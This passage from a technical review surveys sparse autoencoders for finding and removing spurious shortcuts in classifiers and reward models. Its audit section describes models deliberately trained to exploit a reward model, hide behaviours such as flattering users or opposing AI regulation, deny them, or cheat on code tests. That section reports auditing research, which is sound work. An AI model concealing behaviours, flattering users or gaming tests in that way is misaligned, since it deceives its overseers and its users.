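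The last row is a baseline without an SAE, in which the average difference between activations on formatted and plain answers is subtracted from the model's activations. This badly damaged the models, and Sun and colleagues conclude that a good repair requires sparse features. That seems too strong, because they tried only a crude version of the alternative. On two of the models, accuracy was about 20% on Easy and 81% on Hard, so the subtraction seems to have reversed the preference for formatting instead of removing it. Subtracting a smaller amount might have worked better.

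Their main comparison also leaves out the simplest repair, which is to strip the Markdown before scoring. The sparse features they found are mostly in the first few layers and respond to symbols such as the asterisks around bold text, so the criticism about gendered words applies here too. If formatting were the only difference between the three parts of the test, stripping it would bring all of them to about the Normal accuracy of 74%. (The parts may differ in other ways, such as the length of the answers, and then the gain would be smaller.)

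The researchers could generate the 500 pairs only because they already suspected formatting. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers attributes that are harder to delete from a text, including confidence and sycophancy, but it also requires the user to define them in advance. *SAFER* (2025) instead looks for features a reward model *should* use. It compares preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset and keeps the sparse features most relevant to safety. None of these studies tests whether someone could find an unknown shortcut in a reward model.

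### Blind audits of models with hidden behaviour

The closest thing to such a test is a 2025 audit by Anthropic, led by Samuel Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) recounts that the researchers trained a language model with a reward model it could exploit, then judged auditing techniques by how well they helped people diagnose the problem. Four teams audited the model without being told about its hidden objective, and three of them found it.

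Unlike the readers in the profession experiment and the participants in the dog study, these teams had to identify something unknown. But the success of three teams doesn't show how much any one tool contributed, and a tendency to exploit a reward model is very different from a hospital tag. A human audit is also hard to repeat with other tools, because the same auditors would already know the answer.

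In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. The agent, a small Claude model, questioned each version in 16 runs with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

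The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most useful tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It had another language model write many text openings for the suspect model to continue, which doesn't require access to the suspect model's internals. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs helped in some cases. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active features included some about regulation and criticism of government. But with the text-opening tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the known test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking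 general questions about puzzles and code.

This is a poor result for SAEs as a tool for discovering unknown behaviour, though it doesn't test SHIFT directly. The agent's tool listed the sparse features that were most active on 50 general prompts, while SHIFT lists those with the largest effect on the output being investigated. A feature can be very active without affecting the answer, so the agent had much more irrelevant material to read. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect more capable agents to make better use of such tools. A fairer test would give the agent a ranked circuit for a suspicious answer, though someone would have to find such an answer first.

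## Benchmarks that score sparse autoencoders on removing spurious correlations

SHIFT requires a person to read dozens of sparse features in each SAE, which is impractical when comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) made this score, now called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), one of eight tests run on more than 200 SAEs. SCR uses labels for the shortcut to choose which sparse features to ablate, so a high score shows that an SAE keeps the shortcut separate from the task, but not that anyone could have discovered the shortcut with it. A later audit found SCR too unreliable for ranking similar SAEs.

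### How the score works

With the professor and nurse biographies, the steps are:

1. Train a biased probe on male professors and female nurses only, so that it can use gender, profession or both.
2. Train a second probe to predict gender.
3. Rank the SAE's sparse features by their effect on the second probe, and select the top n.
4. Ablate these n sparse features and run the biased probe again, without retraining it.
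5. Measure how often the biased probe now gets the profession right on a balanced set of biographies.

Because the probe is linear and reads the same layer as the SAE, the effect in step 3 has a simple formula. For a sparse feature with direction v and a probe with weights p, it is

$$I = (v\cdot p)\,(\bar f_{\text{pos}} - \bar f_{\text{neg}})$$

where the two averages are the sparse feature's mean activation on texts with the attribute and on texts without it. Suppose v·p is 0.5, and the sparse feature has a mean activation of 2.0 on biographies of women and 0.2 on biographies of men. Its effect is then 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. A sparse feature that is equally active on both gets 0, however large v·p is.

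The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the biased probe matches the oracle's accuracy after the ablation. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the shortcut.

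The accuracies that Marks and colleagues published for SHIFT without retraining can be converted to this scale:

$$S_{\text{Pythia}} = \frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} \approx 0.86 \qquad S_{\text{Gemma}} = \frac{76.0 - 67.7}{95.0 - 67.7} \approx 0.30$$

The ablation scored low on Gemma even though it reduced gender accuracy to near chance. After retraining, the classifier matched the oracle, which would be a score of 1. SCR never retrains the probe, so a low score can mean either that the shortcut survived or that the ablation removed it but disrupted the classifier in some other way.

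These two values are not directly comparable with benchmark scores, because Marks and colleagues chose the sparse features by hand from SAEs at many places in the model, whereas SCR uses a single SAE. Using only one SAE need not lower accuracy much. On Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% profession accuracy with one TopK SAE (a newer type that keeps only the k most active sparse features), compared with 88% with older SAEs throughout the network.

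### What the second probe needs to know

The second probe needs a gender label for each biography. It cannot be trained on the biased training set, where gender and profession always coincide, so it also needs some biographies of male nurses or female professors. SHIFT was designed to work without such disambiguating data. An engineer who had these data could train the oracle on them instead of repairing a biased classifier.

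Because SCR selects features with a second probe, it tests only whether an SAE separates the shortcut from the task and whether ablation then removes it, not whether anyone would recognise the shortcut in a list of sparse features. This limit isn't a flaw in the benchmark, because Karvonen and colleagues present the score as a way to compare SAEs rather than a new method for removing concepts. They note that this way of selecting features corresponds to the "feature skyline" of the profession experiment, which was not part of SHIFT.

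In the 2024 experiments, the score depends little on which attribute is the shortcut. The table gives the biased probes' accuracy on balanced biographies before ablation and after the best ablation with any SAE.

| Model and professions | Profession, before | Profession, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 72% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 63% | 88% | 86% | 53% |
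| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 86% | 65% | 64% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 80% | 55% | 69% | 94% |

On Pythia, the researchers ablated gender. On Gemma, the probes already relied mostly on profession, so removing gender could improve them only slightly. The researchers instead ablated profession and measured how much better the probes became at recognising gender. Either ablation can test whether an SAE separates the two concepts. But turning a profession classifier into a gender classifier doesn't involve judging which concept is irrelevant, as a person does in SHIFT.

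### A language model as the judge

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version closer to SHIFT. It ranks the sparse features by their effect on the biased probe, which requires no gender labels, and uses a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in place of the human reader. For each sparse feature, Claude receives the five passages on which the feature is most active and the five words it promotes most. Claude rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept on a list, and the program ablates the features rated unrelated to the intended label.

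In this experiment, the researchers' example prompt lists "gender" as a concept alongside the professions, so the judge did not have to discover the shortcut itself, though in principle such a judge could. The researchers also adjusted the prompt after comparing the judge's ratings with their own on 60 examples. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge typically erred by giving a related sparse feature a 0.

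SAEs' scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81. An SAE that does well without the filter therefore tends to do well with it, although about a third of the variation in one score is not shared with the other (1 − 0.81² ≈ 0.34). The correlation doesn't measure whether the judge could have picked out the gender features without being told about gender. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues left the judge out to avoid its cost and possible biases, which also removed the only step that resembled discovery.

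### Typical scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the benchmark five times on each of four widely used public SAEs. Chanin is also one of SAEBench's co-authors. These are the average SCR scores:

| Sparse features ablated (n) | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features | GPT-2 small, 32,000 features | Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
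| 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The best of these combinations closes only 41% of the gap to the oracle. The Pythia score of 0.86 is far higher, so the profession experiment on a tiny model seems to have been an unusually favourable case. Scores mostly stop rising between 50 and 100 ablations, presumably because later ablations also remove information about the intended label.

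The smaller Gemma dictionary does better than the larger one until n reaches 100. Karvonen and colleagues found the same tendency for most types of SAE and suggest that large dictionaries split concepts into narrower ones. If one dictionary has a single sparse feature for female pronouns and another has a separate feature for each pronoun in each kind of sentence, ablating ten features removes much less of the concept when using the second dictionary.

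Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep broad concepts. They contain several nested dictionaries, and the smallest has to represent these concepts because it must reconstruct the activation by itself. On Gemma-2-2B, they had the highest SCR scores, and plain ReLU SAEs, the type Marks and colleagues had trained for Pythia, had the lowest. The advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly.

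SAEBench also includes a related test, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as five professions. It then ablates the sparse features that matter most to one probe. The score is high if that probe loses much more accuracy than the others.

Researchers have already used both scores to judge new methods. For example, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) includes them among its tests of a technique that fine-tunes a language model to work better with its SAE. If the scores are unreliable, such comparisons may favour the wrong method.

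### Does a better SAE get a better score?

Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. The simplest problem is random variation. When only the random seed changed, the SCR score of the larger Gemma SAE at n = 10 had a standard deviation of 0.008. Since this estimate comes from just five runs, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93 \times 0.008 \approx 0.03$$

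before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. At n = 500, the threshold is 0.09. The gap between the two Gemma SAEs at n = 10 is 0.11, so it passes easily, but researchers who adjust one setting of an SAE are usually looking for much smaller gains. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three random starting points each. At n = 10, each starting point produced a different winner.

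More training can also lower the score. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them during training. At n = 500, the scores declined. At n = 10, they declined for two of the four, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The score may well rise quickly and then drift down, which would reconcile these results with the 2024 paper, in which Karvonen and colleagues cited improvement during training as evidence that the score works. Their SAEs saw only 200 million tokens and reached 85% of their final score within the first 20 million, while Chanin measured the decline after the first 100 million.

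The most worrying result, from artificial data, is that better SAEs can get worse SCR scores. Chanin generated activations from 16,384 known directions, trained 35 SAEs on them, and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. At n = 10, SCR scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with this measure, but the correlation was negative from n = 50 upwards and was −0.64 at n = 500. Even at n = 10, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

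A likely explanation is that SCR ablates the same number of sparse features, n, for every SAE. In this test, each shortcut was a single true feature or a combination of two. A perfect SAE would represent the shortcut with at most two sparse features, so at n = 10 SCR also deletes at least eight others. A worse SAE may spread the shortcut over ten sparse features, and then ten is the right number to remove. At n = 500, the unnecessary damage would be much greater. If this is right, the problem is the scoring rule, not ablation itself. SHIFT has no fixed n, because a person ablates only the features that look irrelevant.

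The score also depends on how the biased probe is trained. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that with a large batch size (the number of examples per training step), the probe on Gemma hardly learned gender, which left almost nothing to remove. Chanin varied the batch size on the artificial data, using the 35 SAEs plus the perfect one and a few deliberately broken ones. The score's rank correlation with true quality was 0.79 at the standard batch size of 16 and 0.54 at 64, but this comparison used only one random seed. When Chanin instead changed the artificial data, for instance by making the true features active more often, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each of those extremes comes from five SAEs, so part of the difference could be chance.

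SCR can detect incorrect feature directions, which more stable scores miss. Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained SAE, so that each sparse feature was still active on the right texts but pointed the wrong way. The SCR score at n = 10 fell from 0.208 to −0.002. The sparse probing score, which measures how well a few sparse features predict a label, only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, because it depends only on the activations. Ablation also requires the directions to be right. In its present form, SCR can identify a badly broken SAE but can't reliably rank good ones. A version with a better rule for choosing n would still be useful, because switching off a shortcut requires both the activations and the directions to be correct.

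### Known and unknown concepts

In SCR, the shortcut is known before the SAE is used. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs have little advantage on tasks like this and that their strength is discovering unknown concepts. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers her question, even if it is familiar once she sees it. Gender would be unknown in this sense to an engineer who hadn't considered that her profession classifier might use it.

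Their evidence on known concepts includes *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which compares probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Probes trained on an SAE's sparse features did no better than probes trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. They also cite a study of 500 concepts in which ordinary probes and asking a language model both detected concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than an SAE at making a model include a concept in its output.

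We should expect this because the sparse features are computed from the activation, so they can't contain more information than it does, and they lose whatever ends up in the error term. Given labels, an ordinary probe can use everything in the activation. So if an engineer already suspects the hospital tag and has labelled examples of it, an SAE probably won't help them check whether a layer represents the tag.

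A researcher who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut doesn't know what to label, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues apply this idea to news headlines. Their method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the sparse features that predict how many readers engage with them, and has a language model describe each one. Each description serves as a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or a language model working alone, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. In a similar analysis of human preference data, people often preferred toxic answers, the kind of pattern a reward model could learn.

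They also cite research on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a sparse feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

Bad sparse features also matter less for discovery. If a feature is active on only some of the headlines about protests, a researcher can still get the idea of protests from it, relabel the headlines by other means, and test the hypothesis on those labels without the SAE. When the SAE itself has to detect or remove the concept, every headline it misses is an error.

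The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its negative half is stronger than the evidence for its positive half. The negative results come from large comparisons with simple alternatives. Of the two main positive examples, the couplet is a case study, and the headline method comes from a team led by Movva, one of the position paper's two lead authors. Like CircuitLasso, the headline method finds what predicts a label in the data, which a particular classifier may or may not use. On the ambiguous biographies, it would presumably list both female pronouns and words about nursing. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs could uncover spurious cues in medical prediction models, but do not test this.

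They anticipate two objections. The first is that the most important problems, such as controlling what a language model does, involve known concepts, so SAEs' advantage in discovering unknown ones would not justify much more research on them. They reply that many questions in auditing, health and social science begin without a known concept. The second is that their division between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, because newer methods have made SAEs more competitive on known concepts too. They accept this and say they don't mean to rule out such uses.

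AuditBench poses a more direct challenge, because its agent was looking for unknown behaviours and SAEs still gave it little benefit. The results may differ because AuditBench's SAE tool, unlike the headline method, did not select sparse features by how well they predict a specific outcome. An engineer with a suspect classifier has a specific outcome to explain, the classifier's predictions, so her task is closer to the headline study's than to the audit's.

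## Sparse autoencoders on shortcuts in image classifiers

The engineer's model reads X-rays, but Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on text, where a single word such as "she" can serve as a shortcut. In an image, a shortcut may be a compact object like the hospital tag or spread over the whole picture like the blur. Researchers have recently ablated sparse features in image classifiers too. Using a few labelled examples of the cue, they greatly reduced one network's reliance on coloured bandages in pictures of skin. Results for backgrounds vary widely between models, and hardly any of these experiments test whether sparse features would help someone find a shortcut they didn't already suspect.

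### Birds and bandages

Most of the experiments use one of two datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Classifiers therefore learn to use the background and typically do worst on images of waterbirds on land.

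The other dataset comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and contains images of malignant and benign skin lesions. Half of the benign images contain coloured bandages or patches, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a bandage as a sign of a benign lesion, which is dangerous for a patient with a bandage and a melanoma.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artifacts with a clear location, such as bandages and rulers, from those without one, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness. Backgrounds are in between, because they have a location but look different in every picture.

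### Muting units with a few labelled images

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, ESANN 2026) presents a simple procedure. It first trains a small SAE on the activations just before a classifier's final layer. It then uses some images labeled for the cue to compute how strongly each SAE unit's activation correlates with the cue's presence. For example, if the first two of four images contain a bandage, a unit with activations (3, 2, 0, 0) has a correlation of 0.96 with the bandage, and a unit with activations (3, 0, 3, 0) has a correlation of 0. The procedure sets the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstructs the activations from the rest, and passes them to the unchanged final layer.

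The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. The set of 100 labelled images has 25 from each combination of class and cue. The set of 50 has 25 images with the cue and 25 without it, all from one class. Deep feature reweighting is an established alternative that retrains the final layer on balanced data.

| Dataset and network | Before | Muting, 100 labels | Muting, 50 labels | Reweighting, 100 labels |
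|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 / 71.6 | 74.9 / 83.0 | 74.3 / 82.1 | 20.6 / 65.1 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 / 74.2 | 52.8 / 78.5 | 51.6 / 76.3 | 47.0 / 71.8 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 / 82.7 | 83.3 / 90.8 | 81.8 / 90.3 | 78.4 / 88.1 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 / 66.8 | 41.2 / 70.5 | 45.6 / 69.2 | 58.4 / 68.7 |

Muting improved both accuracies in every case, and 50 labels worked about as well as 100. The test set has only 100 images per group, so the worst-group accuracies have standard errors of roughly 4 or 5 points, but the gains are much larger. After muting, AlexNet, the older and simpler network, still had much lower worst-group accuracy than ResNet-50 on both datasets. On Waterbirds, muting with 800 labels brought AlexNet's worst-group accuracy to only 50.3%, while training on equal numbers from each group with the same labels brought it to 72.1%, so a shortage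 of labels doesn't seem to explain muting's lower accuracy there.

The result with 50 labels is useful because all the ISIC examples can be benign, so nobody has to collect images of malignant lesions with bandages, a rare combination that most repairs depend on. However, the method requires one class in which some images have the cue and others don't. The knee data contain no such class if every Grade 2 X-ray has the tag and no other X-ray does.

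Ahsan and colleagues do not report what happens when the muted units are chosen at random. That control would be valuable because accuracy rises quickly as the first units are muted, then stays level until over 70% are muted. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to the percentage of units muted, but it could also mean that the final layer needs very few of the units, in which case many other selections might work too.

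### Removing a shortcut without labels

The ICLR 2026 conference paper *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju) introduces DIAL, a method that needs no labelled images. DIAL works on CLIP, a model trained to convert images and texts into vectors so that a picture and its caption get similar ones. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". DIAL uses these predictions in place of labels.

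It begins by looking for images whose classification seems doubtful. For each class, it averages the vectors of all the images that CLIP assigned to that class. It flags an image if the image's vector is closer to the average of a different class, or if CLIP assigned most of the image's nearest neighbours to a different class. It later changes only the flagged images.

The user then names the cue, for example "land background" and "water background", and CLIP predicts which images show it. DIAL scores the sparse features much as the SCR benchmark does, but uses the text vector of the cue's name in place of the second probe. The text vector has little effect, since the difference in activation between images with and without the cue gives almost the same results alone.

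Finally, DIAL removes the directions with the highest scores from the flagged images' vectors, either wholly or in part.

DIAL+ is meant for shortcuts that the user can't name. For every image, it ablates each sparse feature in turn and records which ablations change CLIP's answer. It treats the features whose ablation most often changes the answer in flagged images as the shortcut. Ideal Words, an earlier method without an SAE, averages the text vectors of prompts that combine each class with each version of the cue, so its user must name the cue. The results follow, again with worst-group accuracy first.

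| Dataset and model | Plain CLIP | DIAL | DIAL+ | Ideal Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 / 68.5 | 52.8 / 71.9 | 42.3 / 68.5 | 60.3 / 79.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 (larger) | 31.9 / 83.7 | 68.7 / 82.6 | 69.2 / 82.3 | 64.2 / 87.7 |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 / 70.2 | 68.4 / 70.7 | 65.5 / 68.9 | 41.4 / 53.1 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 / 61.8 | 48.3 / 61.1 | 48.3 / 61.1 | 23.5 / 56.8 |

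On ISIC and on the larger Waterbirds model, DIAL+ did about as well as DIAL without being given the cue. On the smaller Waterbirds model, it brought almost no improvement. The gain on COVID-19 X-rays, from 44.8% to 48.3%, may come from a single image, since these percentages match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29. The choice of SAE also matters a lot. On the larger Waterbirds model, DIAL's worst-group accuracy was 68.7% with a Matryoshka SAE, but 56.0% and 41.5% with two others.

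DIAL+ depends on the shortcut producing doubtful classifications, and a strong shortcut might not. Suppose CLIP classified birds entirely by background. The "landbird" average would then be the average of all pictures with land in them. A waterbird on land would be close to that average and surrounded by other pictures labelled "landbird", so DIAL+ would not flag it. The knee model could have the same problem, because a network that relies completely on the tag may never produce a doubtful classification.

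It is also unclear whether DIAL+ detects shortcuts in the sense the engineer needs. A sparse feature for webbed feet could change CLIP's answer just as one for waves could, and the accuracy figures don't show which kind the method removed. Yalavarthi and colleagues say that experts could inspect the selected features, but they don't report a test in which anyone used them to identify an unknown cue. The search ranges for the method's settings also differ by dataset and model, so an engineer with a new dataset would have to choose them herself.

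### Why backgrounds are hard to remove

An earlier study had given reason to expect trouble with Waterbirds. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, found that removing the background is difficult even with full knowledge of it. They had a label for each background and a mask marking the bird's outline in each training image. For every unit in a pretrained network's final representation, they used integrated gradients to measure how much it depended on each pixel. Each unit i then got the score

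$$s_i = \overline{|a_i|}_{\text{bird}} - \overline{|a_i|}_{\text{background}}$$

where the two terms are the average size of the attribution on the bird and on the background. They kept the units with the highest scores and trained a linear classifier on them.

With ResNet-50, keeping 100 of the 2,048 units raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A classifier trained on data with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, so most of the gap remained. With DINOv2, selecting units this way made the results worse, apparently because few of its units belonged clearly to the bird or to the background.

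The researchers came much closer to the 82.9% with a linear autoencoder trained to put bird and background in separate parts of its code. A classifier on the bird part scored 78.7%, or 81.7% after a further reduction to 20 dimensions. So ResNet-50's information about bird and background could be separated, but not unit by unit. This autoencoder was not sparse, and it needed labels for both bird and background, with all four combinations equally represented in training.

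Later work has weakened this finding but not overturned it. Ahsan and colleagues obtained 83.3% on ResNet-50 with 100 labels and no masks, but they had first fine-tuned the whole network on Waterbirds, which may have made the two kinds of information easier to separate. Knowing the cue helped much less in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025). Joseph, Suresh and colleagues ablated the sparse features that were more active on images with the cue, at one layer of CLIP at a time. At the best layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. It reached 36.6% when they accepted losses of up to 4% in the other groups. For celebrity faces, with blond hair as the cue and gender as the task, it rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, or to 86.7% when they accepted the same losses.

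(These figures are hard to compare between papers. The same size of CLIP model starts at 22% on the worst Waterbirds group in this study and at 41% in the DIAL paper, perhaps because the prompts differ.)

The SAEs themselves may be part of the problem. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that the activations of standard sparse features on extended regions such as water and grass often contain holes or break into disconnected patches. If many partial features cover a lake, ablating the most obvious ones leaves others that still represent water. Bandages are small and look much alike, so a few features might cover them well.

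Some cues would be hard to separate with any tool. Pahde and colleagues point out that a network may represent natural variation in skin tone together with the colours that indicate a melanoma. Removing the skin tone could then remove evidence of the melanoma.

### What a circuit would add

These methods all select sparse features at a single layer, mostly by how well their activations match the cue, and none of them traces a circuit. A circuit could show how background information travels through the network, so that one could ablate it before it mixes with information about the bird. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds separate best in early layers, and compact cues such as blond hair in later layers. The layers that worked best in their tests fit this idea, but they tested only one cue of each kind, and the gain on Waterbirds under the strict rule was about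 2 points.

The best evidence on circuits in image models comes from Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. Instead of an SAE, they use a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what a network's layers compute:

$$z^{l} = \phi(W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{l}), \qquad \hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{l'\le l} W^{l'\to l}_{\text{dec}}\, z^{l'}$$

Here x^l is the input to the feed-forward block of layer l, z^l is a list of sparse features, φ is a function that keeps most of them at zero, and ŷ^l is the predicted output of that block. A sparse feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer, so the learned weights directly describe how features influence each other.

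The classifier was a linear probe on CLIP. Circuits were computed for images with water and for images with land, and every feature that appeared in only one of the two circuits was then ablated.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 48% |
| Ordinary SAE | 99% | 53% |
| SpLiCE (a person removes concepts such as "bamboo") | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |
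| Random active features | 100% | 22% |

The transcoder did far better than the SAE, but circuit tracing may not be the reason. Chen and colleagues selected the SAE's features by the same procedure, so the comparison mainly shows that transcoder features are better units to ablate. As in SHIFT, the final ablation does not use the connections between features.

More seriously, the table leaves out both groups with water backgrounds. An intervention that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often would also help waterbirds on land and slightly hurt landbirds on land, but the damage would appear among landbirds on water. The ablation quite possibly caused some of this, because most training images with water show waterbirds, so the features found only in the water circuit could include some for the birds themselves.

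Chen and colleagues also use the weights to search for shortcuts automatically. They look for features that strongly influence a class but are rarely active in a broad collection of images of that class. The search found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both matched shortcuts that earlier researchers had reported, so the search can find real ones, but two examples don't show how many it misses or how often it flags features that aren't shortcuts.

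This search doesn't require anyone to guess the cue, but it needs images that are less biased than the training data. If the engineer used only her own Grade 2 X-rays, a feature for the tag would be both influential and active in every image. Chen and colleagues call such features "causal concepts", so the search would classify the tag as legitimate. To avoid this, she would need Grade 2 X-rays from other hospitals.

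### Attribution maps and sparse features on the same shortcut

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared attribution maps with sparse features on the same image shortcut to see which helps people find it. Nobody seems to have tried an SAE on the blur that attribution maps failed to reveal in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. Several studies do use both tools. Darbinyan and colleagues selected units by their attribution maps, and Yalavarthi and colleagues show attribution maps that shift from the background to the bird after DIAL, but only as illustrations.

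Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) come closest in *From What to How*. They trained an SAE with 30,000 directions on CLIP's final layer and used attribution patching to estimate each feature's effect on a prediction. They also measured how well the images that most activate a feature match a list of expected concepts. A feature with a large effect and a poor match is a candidate shortcut, so the method doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance.

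They applied this to a skin lesion classifier trained on CLIP's vectors and found that it relied on background features. Correcting this made the classifier measurably more robust. This is a promising sign that sparse features can expose an image shortcut that nobody has named. But a slight blur might be hard to recognise in example pictures, and someone still has to decide whether a candidate feature is medically irrelevant.

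The examples can also mislead. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a sparse feature that is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together, although its strongest activation is far from the pills. Around 14% of the features inspected at one late layer responded to something other than the image content where they were active. An engineer who labelled such a feature by where it is most active could name the wrong cue, as she could with an attribution map.
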